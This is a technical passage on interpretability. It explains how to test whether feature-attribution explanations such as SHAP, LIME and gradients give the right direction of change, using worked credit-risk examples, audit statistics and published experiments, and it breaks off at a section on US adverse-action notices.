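Neither impossibility theorem appears to have drawn a published rebuttal, and later theory has reached similarly pessimistic conclusions about other methods. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree. Gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and so are counterfactual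 explanations, which give an altered input that would have received a different decision.

This result is compatible with the proof that gradients succeed for small steps. A gradient gives the slope at one point, and if the model can be any differentiable function, that slope puts no limit on the score at any fixed distance away. Similarly, a counterfactual fixes the decision at only one other point.

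Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, and discuss how to modify the algorithms to meet them. As their title suggests, the general idea is to keep the functions simple. A monotonicity constraint also restricts the functions, but it still allows them to curve and rules out only the models in which the direction would be wrong.

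## How to test a directional claim against the model

Anyone who can run a model can check a directional claim without an attribution. They make the change the claim describes, run the model again and compare the two scores. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly end their paper by suggesting that querying a model many times can work better than an attribution, once people have defined what they want to know about the model.

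### From a sentence to a verdict

We can test a directional claim in five steps. Our example is "using less of your credit limit would lower your risk", told to the applicant who uses 5% of her limit and has a risk score of 0.524.

1. Turn the sentence into a feature (credit use), a direction (down), a step size (say two percentage points) and an expected change in the score (a fall). The sentence doesn't mention a step size, so the tester has to choose one before running the model.
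2. Copy the applicant's record and alter only that feature, from 0.05 to 0.03.
3. Run the model on both records and subtract the old score from the new one. Here the difference is 0.553 − 0.524 = +0.029.
4. Record the claim as confirmed if the score moved as claimed, without effect if it did not move, and reversed if it moved the other way. This claim is reversed.
5. Record separately whether the decision flipped. Here the lender declines both records.

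The tester needs to record the decision separately because a person can still fall short of the cut-off even when the claim is confirmed. If the lender has already declined someone, following a reversed claim never changes the decision, because it moves them further from approval. A test that counted only decisions would therefore miss the harm. The tester can detect it by also changing the feature in the opposite direction, after which the lender would approve this applicant.

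Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, call the difference in the third step a forward marginal effect:

$$\text{FME}_j(x, h) = f(x_1, \dots, x_j + h, \dots, x_d) - f(x)$$

Here $h$ is the step, which is negative for a decrease. They recommend the forward marginal effect over the slope because people tend to read a slope as the effect of a whole unit, although the curve may bend within that unit. In one of their examples, this misreading causes an error almost as large as the true change. The forward marginal effect also suits decision trees, because a long enough step crosses a split and captures the jump that the slope misses.

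### Step size

The verdict can depend on the size of the step. Suppose another applicant uses 40% of his limit and has a score of 0.216, and the claim is that using more credit would lower his risk. If he adds 10 percentage points, his score falls to 0.200 and the claim is confirmed. If he adds 20, his score is still 0.216, so the change has no effect. If he adds 30, his score rises to 0.264 and the claim is reversed.

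If the claim includes a step, the tester should use it. Otherwise, in *fmeffects*, a paper on software for these effects, Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) suggest a step that people find natural, such as one kilogram for body weight. If there is no natural unit, they suggest one standard deviation or a share of the interquartile range. These two measures reflect how much people differ from one another, which may be far more than one person can change before applying again.

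A step can also be too small to change the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues moved features by up to 10% of their range and found similar results for limits between 1% and 50%. Below 1%, rounding in the computer's arithmetic sometimes left the output unchanged.

Their definition of the right direction also differs from the one above. They make 20 copies of a case with the feature spread evenly below and above its current value, then compare the average scores of the two halves. This shows whether increasing the feature is better than decreasing it, but not whether increasing it is better than leaving it alone. For the applicant at 40%, with changes of up to 30 points, the average risk is 0.216 for increases and 0.312 for decreases. By this definition he should use more credit, although the full 30-point increase would raise his risk.

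An ICE curve shows the result of every step at once. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues introduced these plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013). Each curve shows how the score for one case changes as one feature runs through its observed values and the others stay fixed, with a dot at the case's actual value. The forward marginal effect is the difference in height between two points on this curve. A responsiveness score summarizes similar information about decisions as the share of a person's possible changes to a feature that would get them approved.

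A claim about one person has to be tested on that person's own curve, because an average curve can hide effects that run in opposite directions. Goldstein and colleagues wanted to replace an older plot that averages the curves of all cases. They trained boosted trees on 1,000 simulated cases in which the outcome falls by 5 for each unit of a feature if a second feature is negative, and rises by 5 otherwise. The average curve was flat, as if the feature hardly mattered, but nearly every individual curve rose or fell steeply. In a model of Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of the homes was also close to flat, although the predicted price rose with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fell with age where they had few.

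If there are too many cases to inspect by eye, a single number can pick out the curves that bend. Scholbeck and colleagues compare the model's curve along the step with the straight line $g$ between its two ends:

$$\text{NLM} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(f(t) - g(t)\bigr)^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 \bigl(f(t) - \bar f\,\bigr)^2\,dt}$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 at the start of the step to 1 at its end, and $\bar f$ is the average score over the step. The measure is 1 for a straight line and negative if the flat average fits the curve better than the line does. It is almost exactly 1 for the first applicant's step from 0.05 to 0.07, and −1.25 for the second applicant's step from 0.40 to 0.70. A low value means the tester should look at the whole ICE curve. It doesn't prove that the direction changes, because a curve can bend sharply and still rise all the way.

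### When a change counts as no effect

The tester also needs a tolerance, the largest change that still counts as no effect. For a tree model it can be close to zero, because many steps cross no split and leave the score unchanged. But in a smooth model almost any step changes the score a little, so with a tolerance of zero, a fall of 0.0001 would confirm a claim even though it is too small to make paying off a debt worthwhile. A sensible tolerance is the smallest change that would matter to the person, and the tester should set it before seeing the results.

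The choice between log-odds and probabilities can also change which claims fall in the "without effect" group. Credit models often work in log-odds, where a change of 0.1 equals 2.5 percentage points of risk at a risk of 50% but only about a tenth of a point at a risk of 1%. Converting log-odds to probabilities cannot turn a confirmed claim into a reversed one, because it never changes which of two scores is higher.

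Some models return a different score each time they run on the same record, as a language model may when asked for a risk estimate. The tester has to run each record several times and compare the averages. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, then 18 runs per record give the difference between the averages a standard error of 0.01, enough to detect a true change of 0.02 at two standard errors. If the difference is smaller than the noise, the claim is undecided and should not be recorded as "no effect", because more runs might reveal an effect.

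### Categories, linked features and unrealistic inputs

A category such as housing status can't increase or decrease, so the claim must name the new category, as in "owning your home would lower your risk". Statisticians have often calculated such effects by setting everyone to a reference category, then to another category, and comparing the scores, so both scores can come from altered records. Scholbeck and colleagues instead compare each person's real record with a copy changed to the new category, and leave out people who are already in it. For example, to measure the effect of rain on bicycle hire, Löwe and colleagues switch only the dry days to rain.

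Other features cannot change alone. If a record contains both income and the loan as a share of income, raising only the income makes the record inconsistent. The tester should also recalculate the share and treat the result as a test of "earning more" rather than of the income column. Forward marginal effects allow this because they can change any number of features in one step and still give a single difference in score.

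Interactions between features limit what a test of one feature can show. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. If both are adverse for an applicant, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so testing each factor separately shows no effect, even though correcting both would remove the penalty. A result of "without effect" therefore means only that changing that feature alone does not change this applicant's score, not that the model ignores the feature.

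A step can also lead to an input unlike anything in the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a feature that ran from −5 to 5, with an outcome equal to its square plus noise. One-unit steps from points above 4 ended outside the data, where the effects became erratic. They advise shortening the step until it ends inside the data, which makes sense for someone who wants to know what the model learned from its data. But if a real applicant could submit the altered record, the lender would score it, so the erratic result matters. The tester should keep such claims, mark them and report the results with and without them. The tester can drop records that nobody could have, such as one for a 20-year-old with 15 years of employment.

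### Claims about a whole range of steps

If a claim is about one fixed step and the model always returns the same score for the same record, two queries settle it. A claim such as "any further borrowing would raise your risk" covers infinitely many steps, so the tester has to decide how many queries are enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for a related question: whether a feature matters at all near a case. Set the case's own score to zero. The test draws $n$ random values of the feature within a range of length $\delta$ and concludes that the feature matters if any of the scores is above zero. The proof assumes that the score never changes faster than $L$ per unit of the feature. If the score reaches $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, it must then stay above zero for a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side of that point, and a random query may land there. The test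 never raises a false alarm, and the probability that it detects a feature that matters is

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a smallest relevant change of 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. When several features move together, each additional feature multiplies the chance of success by 0.4. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000 queries, and they prove that for any test that only queries the model, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

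However, the formula overstates the guarantee. If the score peaks at the end of the range, only one side of the peak lies within the range, and the chance per query falls to 20%. With one feature, it then takes 11 queries to pass 90%. With ten features, the chance per query halves once for each feature, and the number of queries needed rises to about 22 million.

The theorem does not cover direction, but the same limit on the slope, $L$, can be used to test it. If queries are a distance $s$ apart, the score between two neighbouring queries can exceed the higher of their scores by at most $Ls/2$. For example, one claim is that any increase of 2 to 20 percentage points in credit use would lower the first applicant's risk. Her model's slope is never steeper than 1.6, so with queries 0.03 apart, the score between neighbours can exceed the higher one by at most 0.024. All seven queried scores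 are at least 0.028 below her current score, which proves the claim for the whole range.

This argument fails for tree models, because their scores jump and so have no limit $L$. But anyone who can see the thresholds where the trees split can get the complete ICE curve exactly. Along one feature, the score changes only at that feature's thresholds, so one query between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, plus one beyond each end, is enough.

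### Scoring an audit of 200 claims

Suppose an auditor draws 200 directional claims at random from a lender's explanations and tests each against the model. The auditor confirms 140, finds no effect for 35 and finds the opposite effect for 25. The reversal rate is 12.5% of all the claims but 15.2% of the 165 for which the score moved, so the audit report should give all three counts.

Another 200 claims would give a slightly different rate. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

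$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.125$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.6% to 17.8%. The formula treats the claims as independent. If they come from 40 applicants with five claims each, and verdicts within an applicant have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 claims carry only as much information as 91 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 7% to 21%.

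Whether 12.5% is good depends on how well someone could do without any explanation. A simple rule that always states a feature's usual direction (less debt, more income and fewer missed payments lower the risk) needs no access to the model. The auditor can apply this rule to the same 200 features and applicants, with the same step sizes.

| | Confirmed | Without effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
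| Lender's explanations | 140 | 35 | 25 |
| Usual-direction rule | 146 | 35 | 19 |

In this invented audit, the explanations and the rule give the same direction for 170 claims, so they get the same verdicts on those claims, including seven reversals. Only the 30 claims where they differ can help determine which is better. The explanations are right in 12 of these and the rule in 18. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time, so the auditor cannot conclude that the rule is better. But there is also no sign that the explanations add anything to common knowledge about credit, and a reader who saw only "70% confirmed" would not suspect this.

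A rule about typical people will give the right direction for most people. An explanation of an individual score is useful mainly when the model treats that person differently from most, so an audit should include enough of those cases. It should also include enough people close to the cut-off, for whom a wrong direction can mean being refused a loan.

### A direction test on a bladder cancer model

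In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) ran a direction test on models that predict whether bladder cancer will return after treatment. They checked whether the models' predictions matched clinical expectations, rather than whether an explanation matched the model. They took seven claims from published risk guidelines: predicted risk should not fall with higher tumour stage, higher grade, more tumours, larger tumours, more frequent earlier recurrences, greater age, or carcinoma in situ (a flat but aggressive form of the disease).

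The data came from 435 patients in a British trial, of whom 153 had a recurrence. Abbas and colleagues trained boosted trees on 18 features 50 times, each time on a different four-fifths of the patients. In each training set, they changed one feature for every patient to the next-worse value found in the data, such as from stage Ta to stage T1, kept everything else fixed, and counted how often the predicted risk fell. They also calculated how each feature's SHAP values correlate with its actual values across patients.

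| Feature made worse | Tests in which predicted risk fell | Largest fall, percentage points | Correlation of SHAP value with feature value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 | −0.66 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 | −0.85 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 | −0.78 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 | +0.34 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 | +0.87 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 | +0.84 |
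| Earlier recurrence rate | 7.6% | 10.8 | +0.78 |

The average over the seven features was 47.5%. A logistic regression on the same data did only slightly better, at 41.1%.

For stage, the model had reproduced a pattern in its data. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at stage Ta but only 28.4% at T1. Abbas and colleagues think the most likely reason is that doctors treat advanced disease more aggressively, but the trial has no independent measure of treatment to confirm this. For the number of tumours, the model sometimes went against its data. Patients with more tumours had more recurrences, but adding a tumour lowered the predicted risk in a fifth of the tests. Overfitting may partly explain this. By the sample-size criteria that Abbas and colleagues apply, a model with 18 features needs 1,454 patients, and 435 are enough for about five features.

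The usual checks did not reveal the reversals. The model's AUC was 0.718, which is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a random patient whose cancer returned than to a random patient whose cancer did not. Its predicted risks were somewhat higher than the observed frequencies, and a standard correction fixed this calibration error but left the reversals in place. The correction could not have removed them because it passes all scores through a single rising curve, which never changes which of two scores is higher.

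Abbas and colleagues then retrained the model with monotone constraints on the seven features. This removed every reversal, as the constraints guarantee, and the AUC was 0.723, so they did not reduce accuracy. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a similar result for prostate cancer, where constraints based on a survey of clinical knowledge did not worsen performance.

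The constrained bladder model avoids reversals partly because it makes little use of the features concerned. When its 18 features are ranked by the average size of their SHAP values, grade is 15th, stage 17th and carcinoma in situ last. Abbas and colleagues consider this safer than an inverted effect. But they count only falls in risk, so their figures do not distinguish a rise from no change. Three-way scoring would probably class many of the constrained model's results for these features as "no effect" rather than "confirmed".

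The study also gives a percentage of "SHAP violations" for each feature. In the constrained model, where the direction is guaranteed, the percentage is still above zero for six of the seven features and is highest for age, at 10.8%. The main text defines the correlation but not the violations, so these percentages can't be read as the share of patients for whom SHAP gives the wrong direction. If a violation means a negative attribution for a patient of above-average age, for instance, correctly computed SHAP values can produce one. SHAP values measure distance from the average score, and on a curve that gets steeper with age, a patient slightly older than average can have a below-average score.

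The correlations are clearly defined, and they show that the signed SHAP values did contain the reversal for stage, grade and carcinoma in situ. The usual summary plot hid it because the plot showed only the ten most important features, which did not include stage or carcinoma in situ, and its bars gave sizes without signs. A correlation across patients also can't replace testing the model on individual patients. For the number of tumours, the correlation is +0.84, close to a perfect match with clinical expectation, but one test in five was still reversed.

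All 50 training runs used data from the same 435 patients, so the percentages describe one trial and may differ in other trials. Abbas and colleagues mention a second British bladder cancer trial in which a model also learned that the higher stage meant lower risk.

### Why common faithfulness scores miss direction

Researchers rarely test the direction an explanation gives. They more often use a deletion test, in which they remove the features the explanation ranks highest, or replace them with reference values, and measure how far the score falls. They count a large fall as evidence that the explanation is faithful.

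For the U-shaped loan model, a misleading explanation does well on this test. Replacing credit use with its average of 0.5 lowers the score of the applicant at 0.05 from 0.524 to 0.200, so credit use was important. The score of the applicant at 0.95 falls by the same amount, although she needs the opposite advice. Deletion moves each applicant's credit use to the reference value, whether it starts above or below, and the result does not depend on which direction the explanation named.

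Another common score, the prediction gap on important features, is computed by adding random noise to the highest-ranked features and averaging the absolute change in the output. Shanklin and colleagues' reconstruction shows that an explanation affects this score only through its ranking of the features, so two explanations with the same ranking but opposite directions get the same score.

These scores also disagree with one another. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four on-off features and gives a score of 20 to a case with all four on. Switching off a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three explanations of this case using three criteria. Infidelity is the squared error from using the attributions to predict changes in the score. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the two top-ranked features remain,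 and comprehensiveness is the fall when those two are removed.

| Attributions to the four features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation comes out best under each criterion, but the three explanations differ only in the sizes and ranks of their attributions. All the attributions are positive, and switching off any of the four features lowers the model's score. A reader who turned the attributions into directional claims would therefore get the same four claims from each explanation, and tests on the model would show all four to be correct.

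Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring faithfulness is not enough, because an attribution can be read as more than one claim about the model. Developers should therefore choose a criterion that suits how people will use the explanation. If applicants will use it to decide what to change, the criterion has to compare signed changes over steps they might take.

Of the three criteria in the table, infidelity comes closest to testing direction, because it compares the predicted change with the actual one and keeps the signs. For the applicant at 0.05, a two-point decrease in credit use raises the score by 0.029. Treating her SHAP value of +0.191 as a slope predicts a fall of 0.004, while the gradient of −1.44 predicts a rise of 0.029. But infidelity also penalises errors in size, so an explanation that gets the direction right but greatly exaggerates the effect can rate worse than one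 that gets the direction wrong but predicts a small effect.

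## Experiments that compare explainers with the model's response

Several groups have tested explainers by changing features in a chosen direction, rerunning the model and comparing the new score with what the explanation implied. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022, so their figures apply to the software and models of those years. The size of the change varied from a small part of a feature's range to enough to cross the decision boundary, and it partly determines which explainer does best.

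### Small changes to trained networks

In a 2024 PNAS paper, Bilodeau and colleagues followed their impossibility theorem with experiments on trained neural networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 cases per network, 1,600 in total. They moved features by up to 10% of their range, recorded whether higher or lower values gave the better average score, and checked whether the attributions predicted this better than guessing.

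SHAP and Integrated Gradients almost always performed close to random guessing. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data. This fits the theory, since the gradient depends only on the model's behaviour near the case, and so does SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the case.

These networks had learned from real data, so SHAP doesn't fail only on models designed to defeat it. But even if risk rises steadily with debt, a SHAP value for debt is positive only for people with above-average debts, so its sign gives the right direction for only about half of people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the sign of a SHAP value is a poor guide to direction, but weak evidence about how often a trained network's response changes direction.

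### Moving a feature to its average

A SHAP value is more useful to someone who knows the feature's average. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, set the highest-ranked feature to its average, then the next, up to ten features, and measured the predicted log-odds of default after each change.

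One experiment compared two versions of SHAP that differ in how they fill in absent features. The interventional version ignores the values already fixed, while the observational version takes them into account. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the observational one.

For a linear model, the interventional version can't lose this contest. Its attribution is $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the feature's average, so setting the feature to the average changes the log-odds by

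$$w_j(\mu_j - x_j) = -\phi_j$$

Moving the features with the largest attributions to their averages lowers the score at least as much as moving any other set of the same size. The experiment adds evidence that the observational version falls well short of this reduction on real loan data.

The observational version can also give the wrong direction. Suppose the log-odds of default equal an applicant's debt, measured in standard deviations from the average. The number of open accounts has a correlation of 0.8 with debt, but the model doesn't use it, and both features are normally distributed. For an applicant with a debt of 0.2 and an account figure of 1, the observational attributions are

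$$\phi_{\text{accounts}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 1) = 0.4, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = 0.2 - 0.4 = -0.2$$

Closing accounts would leave the score unchanged, while bringing the debt down to the average would lower the log-odds by 0.2. The attributions wrongly make the number of accounts look like the problem and the debt look helpful. The debt gets a negative attribution because it is lower than one would expect for someone with so many accounts.

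Chen and colleagues found the first part of this problem in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model without body mass index to predict death within five years, but the observational version still attributed part of the prediction to it. They consider this useful for studying biology, where a correlated feature may point to a real cause. They recommend the interventional version for an applicant who wants a loan from a particular bank.

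In the loan test, the hypothetical applicants got more help than real ones usually get. The program moved each feature to its average, so nobody had to infer from a positive attribution whether to raise or lower the feature. Some of these changes would be impossible in practice, since age was one of the features.

### Approved neighbours as the background

The average applicant may be a poor target for someone who only wants to be approved. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) replaced the usual background with counterfactual cases, which are those that received the other decision. For each rejected applicant, they computed ordinary SHAP values against the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model would approve. The attributions then explain why the model rejected this applicant when it would approve similar people. A comparison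 with the whole training set may instead be dominated by people in very different circumstances, such as homeowners with old accounts.

Changing the background doesn't turn the sign of an attribution into a direction, so Albini and colleagues add one separately. They call it the derived trend:

$$\tau_j = \operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[x'_j] - x_j\bigr)$$

Here $x'$ is a random case from the approved neighbours. The trend is +1 if the neighbours' average value is higher than the applicant's and −1 if it is lower.

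In the U-shaped loan model, the applicant with 5% credit use has a risk of 0.524. If her nearest approved neighbours are spread evenly between 6.7% and 10%, their average risk is 0.478, so her new SHAP value is +0.046. The neighbours use more credit than she does, so the trend is +1, meaning that she should use more. The declined applicant at 95% also gets +0.046, but with a trend of −1. Ordinary SHAP gave these two people identical explanations, whereas the trend correctly shows that they should change their credit use in opposite directions.

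To measure how useful such an explanation is, the experiment simulates a person who follows it. This person changes only the $k$ features with the largest positive attributions, moving each in its stated direction along a straight line until the decision switches. In the main version, the person divides the effort among the features at random; in another, the division is proportional to the attributions. Distances are measured in percentiles of the population, so moving credit use from the 30th to the 20th percentile and income from the 50th to the 55th gives a total distance of 0.15. Counterfactual-ability is the negative of this distance, or minus infinity if the line never reaches an approval.

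Albini and colleagues trained boosted trees on two lending datasets and one on wine quality, and simulated up to 4,000 rejected cases for each. They compared their method with SHAP on three ordinary backgrounds: the whole training set, the cases with the other label, and the cases for which the model predicts the other outcome. They measured improvement as the share of cases where their method succeeded with a smaller change than SHAP, minus the share where it needed a larger one. This difference was above zero on all three datasets against all three backgrounds, and it tended to grow as the simulated person changed more features. It doesn't show how much smaller the successful changes were.

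The comparison also changed both the background and the way directions were assigned. Ordinary SHAP has no trends, so the experimenters gave it one fixed direction per feature, taken from the feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data. Their own method gave each feature a direction for each applicant. For a U-shaped feature, a fixed direction is wrong for many people however good the attributions are, so some of the gain may come from the individual directions rather than the new background. Giving every method the same individual trends would have separated the two effects.

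The derived trend compares the positions of cases without changing one feature alone and rerunning the model, so it isn't a test of the model. If approved neighbours lie on both sides of an applicant, the trend depends on their average position, which may be in the rejected region.

### How far a local model puts the boundary

A linear model like LIME's can estimate how far a feature must move to flip a decision, as well as in which direction. If it predicts a risk of 0.6 for an applicant, and the predicted risk falls by 0.1 for each unit of income, one more unit should bring the risk to a cut-off of 0.5. In *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) compared such estimates with the actual changes needed. Their program, CLEAR, changes one feature in regular steps, holds the others fixed, and queries the model until the decision flips.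 It then solves the local regression for the change that should have been enough, and the error is the difference between this estimate and the actual change.

In one of their examples, a neural network gave a patient a 72% probability of diabetes. The patient's standardised glucose value was 0.24 and had to fall to −1.08 to flip the prediction. The regression estimated the boundary at −0.72. This was in the right direction but only about three quarters of the necessary fall, so a change of that size would not have flipped the prediction. The estimated changes in body mass index and age were also in the right direction but too small.

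Unlike LIME, CLEAR allows curves and interactions in the regression, forces the fit to pass through the case's actual score, and selects nearby samples that cover both sides of the boundary. It can also add the boundary points found in the search to the regression data. White and d'Avila Garcez tested 100 cases from each of five public datasets and repeated each experiment 20 times. They counted an estimate as faithful if its error was below 0.25.

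| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR with boundary points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris flowers | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit card default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The last column favours CLEAR because its regression was fitted partly to the same boundary points that were used as the correct answers. The middle column is a fairer comparison. The experimenters switched off LIME's default bins and tried several neighbourhood widths, so the bins did not put LIME at a disadvantage here.

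The table counts an estimate as unfaithful whether its direction or only its size is wrong. Most of LIME's errors could be like the glucose example, with the right direction but the wrong size. The 12% for credit card default therefore doesn't mean that LIME gave the wrong direction 88% of the time.

The credit card results show one way a direction can be wrong even when the slope is right. LIME's estimate of the model's score for the case was off by 8 percentage points. Suppose the model's actual score is 0.45, the cut-off is 0.5, and both the model and LIME's line rise by 0.1 per unit of the feature. Increasing the feature by 0.5 units would reach the cut-off. But if LIME's line puts the case at 0.53, the case appears to be above the cut-off already, and the calculation gives a decrease of 0.3 units. CLEAR avoids this error by making its regression pass through the model's actual score.

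A good overall fit doesn't rule out large errors either. In one run on the income data without that constraint, the regression explained 97% of the variation in its neighbourhood and classified 98% of the points correctly, but only 59% of its estimates were faithful.

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, had already traced part of the problem to LIME's sampling. LIME draws samples from the whole range of the data, so broad patterns can outweigh local ones even though nearby samples get extra weight. Their alternative finds the point nearest to the case being explained that gets the other decision, samples evenly in a small ball around that point, and fits the linear model to those samples.

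They illustrated the difference with a random forest on simulated data that form two interlocking crescents. For one case, the nearest stretch of the true boundary sloped downwards, but LIME's line sloped upwards. This is a directional error because a linear boundary $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = c$ has the slope $-w_1/w_2$, which is negative when the weights have the same sign and positive when they have opposite signs. If the slope has the wrong sign, so does one of the two weights, and the directional claim about that feature is reversed.

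On real data, Laugel and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well each linear model separated the forest's two decisions within a small distance of the case. On credit card defaults, LIME averaged 0.67 and the boundary-centred model 0.85. On three other public datasets, the boundary-centred model scored 0.10 to 0.15 higher than LIME. Narrowing LIME's neighbourhood raised its credit card average only to 0.70, so the position of the samples mattered more than their spread. The AUC covers all features together, so it doesn't show how often a particular feature had the wrong sign.

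### Directions lost by averaging

Analysts often average attributions over many cases to summarise a whole model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested how averaging affects the direction attributed to features in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and computed SHAP values for the probes.

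To measure a feature's effect, they switched it off inside the language model and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For each of 100 sentences, they calculated the rank correlation between the signed effects and the signed SHAP values, using either that sentence's SHAP values or averages over many sentences. Switching off a feature that is already inactive in a sentence can't change anything, so they repeated the comparison with active features only.

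| Probe | Features compared | SHAP for the sentence | Averaged SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | all candidates | +0.135 | −0.158 |
| Linear | active only | +0.144 | −0.311 |
| Small neural network | all candidates | +0.102 | −0.239 |
| Small neural network | active only | +0.094 | −0.438 |

The values for the individual sentence matched the effects better than the averages did in 86% to 92% of sentences. They still matched the effects poorly, with correlations of about 0.1. The gap is large mostly because the averages gave the wrong direction.

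For the linear probe, simple algebra explains why the averages carry so little information about direction. The average of $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$ over many sentences is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean in the sentences explained and $\mu_j$ is its mean in the background. If both sets are random samples from the same collection, as they were here, the bracket is only sampling noise, and so is its sign. The background had just 100 sentences, and the same 100 served throughout, so a chance excess of some features in it would have affected every comparison. That may be why the correlations came out negative and not near zero.

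Another test in the same study supports this reading. Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each of 116 features slightly and compared the effects with the averaged SHAP values and with the linear probe's weights. The averaged values had a correlation of −0.054 with the direction of the effect, which is indistinguishable from zero. The weights, which are slopes, had a correlation of +0.410, so averaging had discarded information about direction that the probe contained.

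The weak results for single sentences probably have a different cause, which is that SHAP explained the linear probe while the experiment measured the language model. For the probe, the sign of an active feature's SHAP value usually matches the slope, because an active feature is usually above its average. But the probes classified only about three quarters of sentences correctly, and a feature that helps a probe recognise a positive review may not make the language model prefer "wonderful". The low correlations therefore reflect differences between the probe and the language model as well as any fault in SHAP.

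Most summary plots average the sizes of SHAP values without their signs, which avoids cancellation but leaves no direction. *φ-Table* (2025) proposes reporting a direction next to each feature's importance, together with its uncertainty and its stability when the analyst resamples the data. The direction comes from a coefficient that summarises the trained model's response over a sample of cases, and an important feature may have no clear direction. In the U-shaped loan model with evenly spread applicants, credit use is the only feature that matters, but a straight line fitted to the scores is flat. The lack of a clear direction is a useful warning for someone reading a summary, but a coefficient for the whole sample can't show the direction for an individual applicant.

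*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) scores the direction of attributions case by case, using models of house prices. It counts how often the attributions for floor area, building grade and traffic noise agree with the expected effect on price. SHAP variants that compare pairs of houses agreed most often for all three features. But the standard is human expectation, so if a model had wrongly learned that noise raises prices, a faithful explainer would score worse than one that showed noise lowering them.

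### Matching the explainer to the model and the step

The gradient is the natural choice for smooth models and short steps, and Bilodeau and colleagues' tabular results support this. SmoothGrad can help when the slope fluctuates over distances too short to matter. Neither method is useful for an ordinary tree ensemble, because its slope is zero almost everywhere.

Suppose a tree with a single split gives a risk of 0.6 to incomes below 30,000 and 0.4 to all others, and an applicant earns 28,000. If LIME without bins samples with a standard deviation of 500, its coefficient is close to zero because almost no sample crosses the split. With a standard deviation of 5,000, about a third of the samples cross it, and the coefficient is roughly −0.015 per thousand. The negative sign is correct for a rise of 2,000 or more, but a rise of 1,000 would not change the risk. The width of LIME's neighbourhood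 should therefore be similar to the change in income the applicant is considering. SHAP's value for this applicant is +0.14 if 70% of the background earn at least 30,000, and it would be the same for someone earning 10,000.

Interventional SHAP suits a move to the background average in a linear model, where it gives the exact change. CLEAR, a boundary-centred linear model, or SHAP with approved neighbours and derived trends are better candidates for a move across the boundary. The experiments supporting these candidates cover small neural networks, random forests and boosted trees.

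Explainers aimed at the decision boundary can still mislead someone who moves only part of the way towards it. For example, suppose an applicant uses 20% of her credit limit and has a risk of 0.55. Her risk would rise to 0.60 at 30% use, then fall below the cut-off of 0.50 at 45%, and no lower level of use would get her approved. The derived trend correctly points towards higher use, since she can be approved only there, but the gradient also correctly shows that a slight increase raises her risk. If she can add only ten percentage points before she applies again, following the trend will raise her risk from 0.55 to 0.60.

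## Reasons given to people refused credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its reasons in a letter called an adverse-action notice, and many lenders now take those reasons from attribution scores. The notice rarely specifies what to change or by how much, but people who want a loan have an obvious reason to read it as advice.

### What the law requires

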